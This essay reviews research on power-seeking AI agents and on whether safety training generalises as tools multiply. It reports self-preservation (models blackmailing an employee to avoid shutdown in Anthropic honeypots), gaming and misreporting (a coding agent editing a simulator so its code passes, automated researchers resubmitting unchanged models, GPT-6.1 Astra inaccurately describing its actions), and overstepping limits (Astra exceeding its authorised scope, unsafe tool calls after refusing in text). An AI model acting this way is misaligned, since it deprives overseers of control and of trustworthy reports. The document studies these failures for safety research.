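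The even odds between two actions hold whether Sia's desires concern only an action's effects or also the action itself. Gallow proves the bias towards leaving less to chance only for desires that also concern the action, which work much like the recording device that Ofer described. Suppose one button is certain to send an agent to the mailroom, another to send it to the kitchen and a third to shut it down. If the agent's desires about which button it presses are independent and identically distributed, each button is best a third of the time. If a designer adds nine more shutdown buttons, some shutdown button is best ten times in twelve. If the agent's desires concern only where it ends up, the extra buttons don't change how often shutdown is best. Gallow defends including desires about actions because a real agent might, for example, dislike interrupting its work to acquire power. That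 is reasonable, but few goals are likely to depend on which of ten identical buttons an agent presses.

### When power is a good predictor

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim that Gallow and Thorstad question. Tarsney considers agents that maximise expected utility over a finite set of final outcomes, with random utilities that favour no outcome in advance. An agent's power depends on which lotteries (probabilities for each outcome) it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, an agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position expands the available lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even accept some risk to get there.

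This gives a fairly general argument that an agent will favour survival. An agent that stays on can usually do nothing, which, with some idealisation, has the same result as being destroyed. Staying on therefore lets it reach that result and others as well. The argument can fail for the broader desires Gallow considers, because an agent with those desires can value being destroyed differently from surviving without acting. The disagreement is partly about whether an agent's goal depends only on results or also on how they come about.

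Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what such agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 25% instead of 11%. Both positions offer ten actions, so counting actions can't predict which position a random agent will choose.

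The prediction is much better when an agent can gain nearly absolute power, meaning it can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with almost every goal, though an agent may still decline it if its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up too much. A tool that gives an agent broad control over people and institutions could therefore matter more than thousands of tools with small, specialised effects. But if other agents are strong enough to resist, trying to gain such control may be risky and close off other desirable options.

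Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power is about as likely as an attraction to it, so adding preferences about power needn't remove the overall tendency to seek it. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, however. Developers can train an aversion into an agent, and the tendency then depends on how well that training works. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

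## Does training against specific behaviours get harder as the ways multiply?

Developers usually train an agent to avoid a behaviour by penalising examples of it. If each penalty teaches the agent to avoid only the penalised route to power, developers need a penalty for every route, and a richer action space makes training much harder because it offers more routes. If the agent learns from the examples to avoid power-seeking in general, the number of routes may hardly matter.

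### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, described the pessimistic case in the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose an agent judges X to be the best option, and its developers add a penalty meant to rule X out. The next-best option may then be the closest thing to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

In Yudkowsky's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and organises files. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of new options and plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a large penalty for that, so the AI plans to give them cocaine instead. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, so it starts researching a drug that isn't on the list. When they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans instead,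 and then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The last patch seems to work, and the AI goes back to harmless tasks. It then becomes too capable for the programmers to edit against its will, and notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions. First, the agent must search for whatever serves its goal, so that it would choose a substitute for the same reason as the original. Second, there must be too many similar options for developers to describe them all. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a ban on the centre square rules it out because we can check the other eight. Third, the developers must be unable to say exactly what they want. Chess has too many positions to list, but a chess program needs no patches because it has an exact definition of winning. He concludes that AIs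 should choose among approved kinds of strategy instead of everything that nobody has banned yet.

Something similar happened in a naval wargame in the early 1980s, when Douglas Lenat designed his fleet with the help of a program called Eurisko. The rules required players to hold some ships back as fuel tenders, and Eurisko led Lenat to use warships as tenders that could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new trick was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it didn't make the fleet less agile.

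Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that nobody sensible would build a system that maximises one thing minus a list of ad hoc penalties, because that "looks totally doomed". He took Yudkowsky's argument as a reason to reject such designs. Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a large set of options. He thought that even agents designed to do what people approve of would end up doing so.

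### Learning the pattern behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, suggested that an AI could treat patches as examples. In his scenario, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its developers forbid breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. From these two patches, the robot could infer that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong pointed out that even the first patch requires some generalisation, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. He hoped that an AI could eventually infer very different restrictions from a varied set of patches, but left open whether it would learn to manipulate people instead.

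One reader thought neural networks would help, because they tend to learn simple rules and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule that mentions colour. Another answered that this is reassuring only when the rule we want is the simpler one. If a person rewards an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits the data and may well be simpler than "do what the person wants".

### Three illustrative models

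Three simple models show how much depends on what the agent learns. They are illustrations, and real training won't match any of them exactly.

In the coverage model, training has to show the agent each route being penalised. With N equally likely routes, the share that the agent hasn't seen after m examples is

(1 − 1/N)ᵐ ≈ e^(−m/N)

If each training example penalises one of N equally likely routes to power, chosen at random, 10,000 examples will miss on average about 0.005% of routes when N is 1,000, but 99% when N is a million. Developers need about 4.6 examples per route to reduce the missed share to 1%, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to N. A finer action space could therefore make this training impractical. If a route has ten moves and each can be made at ten equivalent speeds, that one route becomes ten billion, and training that treats them all as different needs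 about 46 billion examples. If training treats routes with the same effect as one route, the number of examples needed stays the same.

Real routes aren't equally likely. Suppose 90% of an agent's attempts use 100 common routes and the other 10% are spread over a million rare ones. After 10,000 examples, training has almost certainly covered every common route but only about one in a thousand of the rare ones. The problem appears 90% solved, but an agent that still seeks the master key can switch to the rare routes. Developers would notice the switch if they kept sampling from the updated agent. A model learns only from what it tries, so earlier safety training can keep it from learning harmful behaviour by making harmful attempts rare, as *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found. However, it can also leave developers with no harmful attempts to penalise.

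The concept-learning model assumes that the agent picks one rule from a set H of candidates, one of which is correct. It uses a standard bound, which Mohri proves in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, a university lecture. The number of examples that suffices is

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

|H| is the number of candidates, ε is the error rate we will tolerate and δ is the chance that learning fails to meet it. A rule with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

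With 2²⁰ (about a million) candidates, 1,700 examples are enough for 1% error with 95% confidence. Squaring the number of candidates raises this only to about 3,100. The formula doesn't include the number of routes.

In the bottleneck model, every route passes through one of a few states, so penalising those states is enough. The office robot may have thousands of ways to reach the kitchen, but it can't open the locked rooms without picking up the key card. Developers who penalise holding the card don't have to consider how the robot got it. New actions cause trouble only if they open a route that avoids every penalised state, as using a lock pick would. Developers also have to know which states matter and detect them, which is much easier for holding a card than for having influence over the caretaker.

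The table shows how many examples each model needs for 1% error, with 20 equally likely bottleneck states.

| Model | 1,000 routes | 1,000,000 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4,600 | 4.6 million |
| Concept learning, 2²⁰ candidates | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Bottleneck, 20 states | 90 | 90 |

The coverage and concept-learning models differ in what the learner assumes. Mohri considers cases that differ in n yes-or-no features. If a rule can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, there are 3ⁿ candidate rules. With ten features, 149 examples then suffice for 10% error with 98% confidence. If any set of cases could be the forbidden set, there are 2^(2ⁿ) candidates and the bound rises to about 7,100. With twenty features, the figures are 259 and 7.3 million. Mohri notes that learning arbitrary sets does require exponentially many examples, so the large figures aren't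 just the result of a loose bound. The coverage model therefore applies to a learner that considers every possible set of forbidden routes.

A language model with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(16 billion) rules, for which the bound requires about a trillion examples. The figure of 1,700 would apply only if pretraining had already narrowed the plausible rules to about a million, and nobody knows how to count them.

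### When the examples fit the wrong concept

The learning bound also requires the examples in training and in use to come from the same distribution. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses the invented word "saferous", meaning safe while some condition holds and dangerous when it doesn't, to show what can happen otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training, the examples fit "safe" and "saferous" equally well, just as the training examples in CoinRun fitted both goals. Adding a new tool could easily break the condition, because no training example involved that tool. An agent might still prefer "safe" because it is the simpler concept, but then its safety depends on that preference and not on the number of examples.

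Training examples sometimes omit the information that determines whether an action is safe. Deleting a folder may be fine if the agent has permission and a serious breach if it doesn't. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, a 2026 position paper, argues that if the input leaves out the user's intent and the agent's authority, training on inputs and outputs can teach only a surface correlate of safe action. Adding shell access makes this problem more pressing, because the same few commands can be routine or harmful depending on who owns the files.

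Safe behaviour may also be harder to generalise than competence. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) that the best way to do a task safely can change much more from task to task than the best way to do it without regard to safety. For example, if a delivery robot's destination moves by ten centimetres, its shortest path hardly changes. But if the robot has to go round a wet patch, the same move may switch the best safe path from the left side of the patch to the right.

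Slutzky and colleagues studied linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the action and a disturbance. They compared the best controller for each task with the best safe controller, meaning one that must also withstand worst-case disturbances. For each kind, they measured the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio between a change in the controller and the change in the task that causes it. Under some technical conditions, this constant can be arbitrarily larger for the safe controllers. In experiments with a simulated quadcopter and a language-model agent doing customer-service tasks, learners imitated safe and unsafe teachers about equally easily on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. The experiments didn't vary the number of actions, so they are only indirect evidence about action spaces,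 but they suggest that an agent may learn to use a new tool before it learns to use it safely.

### Why a small average error misleads

Suppose training succeeds and the agent misjudges only 1% of plans. If it compares 100 independent plans, the probability that it misjudges at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 plans, this is almost certain. The agent won't necessarily choose a misjudged plan, but optimisation favours bad plans that the agent mistakes for excellent ones.

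The probability falls to about 10% if the 100 plans are not independent but are ten versions each of ten ideas, and the agent is right or wrong about all versions of an idea together. Finer actions that produce near-copies of the same plan therefore add little risk, while new tools that allow substantially different plans add more.

Extra attempts don't make an agent safer if it stops at the first plan that passes an imperfect check, because the share of dangerous plans among those that pass stays the same. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that bad solutions that pass the check, or false positives, limit what repeated sampling can achieve on programming tasks. Because false positives also did harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

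A reward model with a small average error can still be badly wrong about rare responses. Let ε be its root-mean-square error over the responses a language model normally gives. Its score for a response that occurs once in N times can be off by ε√N, because the squared error of Nε² adds only ε² to the average. A search over N responses includes such a response 63% of the time. If ε = 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the score can be off by 0.1 for a response that occurs once in 100 times, and by 1, the entire range, for one that occurs once in 10,000.

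Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved this more generally for best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. More responses improve the chance of finding a good one, but if the reward model's error is ε, the possible loss from that error grows as ε√N, and in some cases the actual loss grows at that rate. They also proposed a method that is more cautious about responses the original model rarely gives, where the reward model is least reliable, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as N increases. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N sampling rose and then fell as N grew, while their method avoided the decline.

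The frequency of very large reward errors also determines whether a KL penalty for moving away from the original model helps. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if these errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty can still bring unlimited real improvement. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme ones are much more common, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the original model. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warned that future sources of reward might not.

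### How much information would be enough?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, used a fixed reward model in place of human judges. As they optimised harder against a second model trained on its judgements, the true reward first rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much further developers can go with more data. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most about

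σ√(2 min(K, ln(pM)))

where K is how far the policy may move from the original in KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons between responses, p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt and σ is the spread of true rewards. Once data is the limit, doubling the gain means raising pM to the fourth power, from 1,000 to a trillion for example. The proof treats the reward of each response as independent of the others, much as the coverage model does for routes. Aouad and colleagues nevertheless found that the formula fitted experiments with real reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons very well. Those experiments measured the average quality of answers, which may scale differently from rare power-seeking.

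Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider agents that fully optimise for outcomes. In one example, a coding agent earns reward for reducing outages on an energy grid and passing simulated tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Developers can patch any such failure once they find it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible failures to list in advance.

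Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe reward function must contain at least D/p bits of information about what the designers want. The term p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over possible environments. D measures how far the required performance exceeds what the agent would achieve with an unrelated goal. If the required performance is 0.5 and the agent would achieve 0.01 with an unrelated goal, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the reward function then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes. They expect the requirement to be vastly larger in practice, because an outcome can be a record of everything that happens over a long period.

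The theorem assumes that learning about one outcome gives no information about another. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes with the same reward, but argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. Their conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable in one environment in 1,000. The agent can then reach at least one of them in 63% of environments, and the factor 1/p falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. Broad concepts could therefore make the problem far easier, if the agent learns them correctly. Marklund and colleagues also show that an agent with limited information can do better than the starting point if it doesn't optimise too hard.

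*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that the number of aspects of quality that need checking grows at least with the square of the number of tools, because tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If developers keep checking the same number of aspects, the checked share shrinks, so the same model should do worse on unchecked aspects when it has more tools, which would be useful to test. The paper also claims that a single overall score can control only one direction of behaviour, which seems too strong. If a single score equals minus the total damage in a thousand rooms, the agent has to protect every room to get the maximum, though developers still have to build a score that captures damage in all of them.

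### Rules, reward models and principles

A list of forbidden commands fits the coverage model, since every new phrasing or tool may leave a gap. A rule that blocks a payment or the use of a password can fit the bottleneck model, but only if every route needs that payment or password.

Learned reward models are closer to concept learning as long as the agent gives ordinary responses. Once the agent searches hard for a high score, the reward model's average error is no longer a good estimate of its error on the responses the agent finds. A larger action space can make this worse by allowing new kinds of plans.

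Training a model in character or principles is meant to influence which concept it learns. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that explaining why some actions are better can work better than demonstrations alone. In another experiment, Anthropic trained two models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by valuing affordability and the other by pro-American values. Both models then trained on identical examples of those preferences, but each generalised in line with the explanation it had been given.

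Principle training could also remove the first of Yudkowsky's conditions. A robot that doesn't want to enter the locked rooms won't look for another way in when it gets a lock pick. But the robot may have learned only to stay out while the caretaker is watching.

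## How well has training against specific behaviours worked?

Developers have to test an agent on cases that its training left out to find out whether it has learned a general restriction or only a list of forbidden cases. Some of these tests change only the wording or the story, while others change the actions available to the agent, for example by giving tools to a model that learned its restrictions in chat. The second kind is more useful for judging the effect of an action space, but it is less common.

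### Training Claude not to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic placed language models in fictional companies as agents that handled emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless the employee called off the shutdown. Resisting shutdown this way is a form of power-seeking.

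Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of training this behaviour away. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved on average.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
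| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, ordinary safe responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, responses that discuss values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% or less |

Training on roughly 10,000 ordinary responses, each showing an assistant turning down a temptation much like those in the test, left about two thirds of the misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues reduced it far more by using similar dilemmas with better responses. They generated these responses with extra instructions about ethics in the prompt, then removed the instructions before training. The new responses explained why the assistant declined, so the model learned from those explanations.

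In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, in plain chats without tools. Training on these chats still worked as well on the honeypots, where the model acts through tools, as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

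This result is hard to reconcile with the coverage model, because the training contained none of the routes in the test. It also shows that, at least in these three scenarios, a model can learn a restriction without tools and still follow it when given tools.

Training on dilemmas similar to the honeypots lowered the honeypot rates but did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated audit, where the advice-trained model did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Penalising the visible signs of a behaviour can hide it without removing it.

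Wording alone also affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although it could take the same actions. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that in unfamiliar situations the model relies on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a fairly easy test of whether the gains would last.

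One experiment by Kutasov and colleagues did change the list of tools. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour had used chats without tools. They added tool definitions to some of these chats without changing the user's request. The tools were never useful for the request, but the model's honeypot scores improved somewhat faster. The same chats also got longer and more varied background instructions, so we can't tell how much the tools contributed.

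After this progress, Anthropic looked for failures in other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These findings show that a test for blackmail covers few of the ways an agent can misbehave. They aren't evidence that training against blackmail pushed the agents towards other misbehaviour, because the scenarios were new.

### Letting AI agents design the training

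*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more optimistic results. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already built an agent that fine-tunes models against problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Chen and colleagues covered ten problems, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, and the agents could use the scores to improve their next proposal. They never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

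Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

closed fraction = (score after − score before)/(1 − score before)

For example, if a model is honest in 40% of cases before training and 91% afterwards, the method has closed 85% of the gap. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. This penalised methods that fixed one version of a problem but neglected another. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score only 0.43, compared with 0.63 under an ordinary average.

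Anthropic reports that, on deception, the best automated method closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues also note that picking the best of about 150 methods inflates its score. The 85% was measured on benchmarks where the agents were trying to improve their scores.

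The methods did generalise, however. For all ten problems, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they beat the untrained models in almost all the automated audits, which ran for up to five turns. Varying the training target seems to have mattered, since optimising a single benchmark did not produce a method that generalised.

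The power-seeking experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion parameters. It targeted harmful or covert actions that the model takes for an advantage it doesn't need. Two of the benchmarks came from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-adventure games that measures how much power players gain and how much harm they do. Nearly all the agents' methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. The held-out test used other games from the same collection, so the model faced the same kind of choice in new stories.

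Of the ten problems, only prompt injection had a held-out benchmark that switched to an agent with tools. In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The training helped on that benchmark too, which is encouraging, but resisting someone else's instructions is different from not seeking power on one's own initiative.

Much misbehaviour remained on some problems. In two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The trained models may also have become less useful. Their scores for following detailed instructions fell in all ten experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although each drop was within the margin of error.

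Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit that produced this score, so the score doesn't show how the model would do on a different audit.

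All of this requires a benchmark on which the bad behaviour shows up. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise against if a failure is unknown or very rare, as would be the case for a rare route to power that only a new tool makes available. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Chen and colleagues did catch their automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

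### The same request in chat and with tools

Developers have mostly trained models to give written refusals to harmful requests. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested whether eight models still refuse when they can act. They gave each model the same harmful requests in an ordinary chat and then changed the setting in steps. First, they added instructions encouraging the model to act as an agent, but gave it no tools. Next, they listed the tools it would need but told it to answer in words. Finally, they told it to call a tool. The table gives the refusal rates for four of the models.

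| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools listed, answer in words | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 64% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 85% | 78% |

The agent instructions made little consistent difference, but listing the tools lowered refusals in all eight models. Depending on the model, between 36% and 88% of the total drop occurred before anyone told the model to use a tool. The users' requests stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the available actions matter as well as the wording of the task. Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to detect refusals in chat, but in the other settings they checked for calls to the relevant tools, so small differences between the columns may not mean much.

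Chat refusals also poorly predicted how a model would behave with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused about equally often in chat, but Gemma refused eight times as often as Llama when told to act.

Rodríguez and colleagues then examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a request, and found that the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present. But the models needed a stronger signal of harm before they refused, and adversarial text broke their refusals more easily. A model can therefore recognise harm but apply that knowledge less strictly to its actions than to its words. This complicates the concept-learning model, in which learning the right rule is enough.

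In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked only at requests that a model had refused in chat. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and defined 20 forbidden actions, such as placing an order without the required approval. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When given tools and ordinary prompts, it took a forbidden action on about 150 of those 289, or 52%. The other four models did so for 10% to 29% of the requests they had refused.

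Here the wording changed along with the actions, because the prompts for agents named particular tools. Command R had the lowest figure because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe, and the model tended not to use tools for harmless requests either.

Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most of these cases, the model stopped calling tools rather than finding a safer way to use them.

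Safety reminders in a model's background instructions helped, but not reliably. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, a reminder cut the share of refused requests in which the model still took a forbidden action from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports a similar problem in six frontier models. It counted 219 cases in which a model given safety reminders refused in text but still attempted a forbidden tool call.

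### When the model doesn't need the tool

A model that avoids an unsafe tool call may still cause the same harm in another way. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models a tool for reading web pages, together with 296 harmful requests and a relevant page for each. They counted harmful answers whether or not the model had used the tool:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

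Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of the requests, and all of those calls led to harmful answers. But it also gave harmful answers from memory to 64.5% of the rest. Its overall rate of harmful answers was therefore about 67% (0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.645). Llama-3.1-8B used the tool for 70% of the requests but gave harmful answers to only 42%, because it never gave one without the tool.

A developer who counted only tool calls would have judged Mistral-7B the safest of the seven models. But the tool mostly gave the model another way to get an outcome it could already reach, so training it not to use the tool would have achieved little.

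Nawal and colleagues also found that in about a third of the harmful tool calls, the model refused in writing but fetched the page anyway. Someone reading only its answers would have missed these calls.

### Does the training carry over, and does it last?

Nawal and colleagues then trained models to refuse the same harmful requests in plain text and tested them on those requests with the web tool available. In three cases where the model still used tools for harmless requests, it made fewer unsafe calls, though some remained. Each result came from a single training run, so this is only tentative evidence that refusal training in chat carries over to tool use.

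The advice dataset for Claude seems to have carried over much better. The advice explained the principles involved, which may have helped, but Claude Sonnet 4 is also a far more capable model, and Nawal and colleagues tested whether models help with a harmful request rather than whether they blackmail someone to stay in operation.

Safe behaviour can generalise poorly even when the actions stay the same. Slutzky and colleagues' customer-service agent used the same kinds of browser commands on every task. When its teacher followed safety rules, the agent's imitation error rose by 57%, from 16.5 on the training tasks to 25.9 on new ones. When the teacher ignored the rules, the error rose by only 7%, from 15.8 to 16.9. These errors measure how far the agent's outputs were from the teacher's, not how often it behaved harmfully.

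Safety training in tool use can at least survive later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used 144 tasks with simulated tools, in which an agent can cause harm even though nobody asks it to. The four models had already received safety training from their developers but still behaved unsafely on these tasks. The researchers gave them further safety training, then trained them to be more helpful, and 84% of the gains from the further safety training remained. If that safety training had cut unsafe behaviour from 50% to 25%, losing 16% of the gain would have brought it back up to 29%.

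The restriction lasted longer than the researchers had expected from earlier work on chat models, where later training often undid safety training. This result doesn't establish whether the restriction would extend to a tool the agent had never seen.

### How misbehaviour changes with the number of tools

None of these studies measures how the amount of misbehaviour left after training varies with the size of the action space. Rodríguez and colleagues come closest, but they only compare no tools with seven general tools plus those needed for the request. We don't know whether refusals would have fallen further with seventy tools, or whether most of the change comes from having any tools at all.

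A direct test would give an agent, say, ten tools, train it against a specific behaviour, and then measure how often it shows that behaviour with ten, a hundred and a thousand tools. The extra tools would duplicate the old ones in one version and offer new ways to gain money, access or continued operation in another. The test would also need a third version with many irrelevant tools, because a long list could make the agent overlook its instructions.

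If adding duplicate actions increased misbehaviour, the training would have failed to make the agent treat equivalent actions alike. If only tools with new effects increased it, the number of actions would matter much less than what they let the agent do. The existing studies can't separate these possibilities, because they compare different tasks, different models or a single change from chat to tools.

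### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month to do complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

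The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI didn't identify in its public comments. Progress against these behaviours in one model therefore doesn't guarantee that the next will be as safe.

The model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes cases where the model relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

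The number of tools may matter more for a persistent agent than for one that stops at the first obstacle. An office robot that has learned not to give up can do little about a locked door if it can only push. With a lock pick and a telephone, it might break in or talk the caretaker into opening the door. This explanation is speculative, since the news reports give no rates and OpenAI still plans to investigate why the model got worse.

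## What do planning and long tasks change?

Compared with an agent that answers a single question, an agent on a long task may care more about the distant future, divide its time into more steps, look further ahead when it plans, and have more chances to break a rule. These differences affect power-seeking in different ways, though people often group them together as "long-horizon" behaviour.

### Patience and the off switch

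Suppose the caretaker is about to switch off the office robot. The robot can allow this, or it can enter a one-way passage of 20 cells and then settle in any of nine rooms at the far end. Each cell, each room and "off" has its own random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, which the robot collects at every step it spends there. The share of goals that favour the passage is

(1 − γ²⁰) × ½ + γ²⁰ × 9/10

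γ²⁰ is the share of the total weight that falls after the passage. On average, a cell in the passage is worth ½ and the best of nine rooms is worth 9/10, so the formula gives the average value per step of staying on. It also gives the share of goals that favour staying on, because the uniform reward for "off" falls below any value x with probability x. The table adds a version in which a new tool lets the robot open 99 rooms instead of nine.

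| Discount factor | Goals that favour staying on, 9 rooms | Goals that favour staying on, 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 54.9% | 56.0% |
| 0.99 | 82.7% | 90.1% |
| 0.999 | 89.2% | 98.0% |

An impatient robot hardly benefits from the new rooms, because discounting puts most of the weight on the passage. If the rooms opened directly off the corridor, the shares would be 90% and 99% at every discount factor. Patience therefore makes avoiding shutdown optimal for more goals when the extra outcomes take time to reach. In Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about trained agents, too, more states count towards the guarantee when the agent is patient.

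But a patient robot has little reason to resist a temporary shutdown, provided it expects its goal and options to be unchanged afterwards. If the caretaker switches it off for ten steps, those steps account for 65% of the total weight at γ = 0.9 but only 1% at γ = 0.999.

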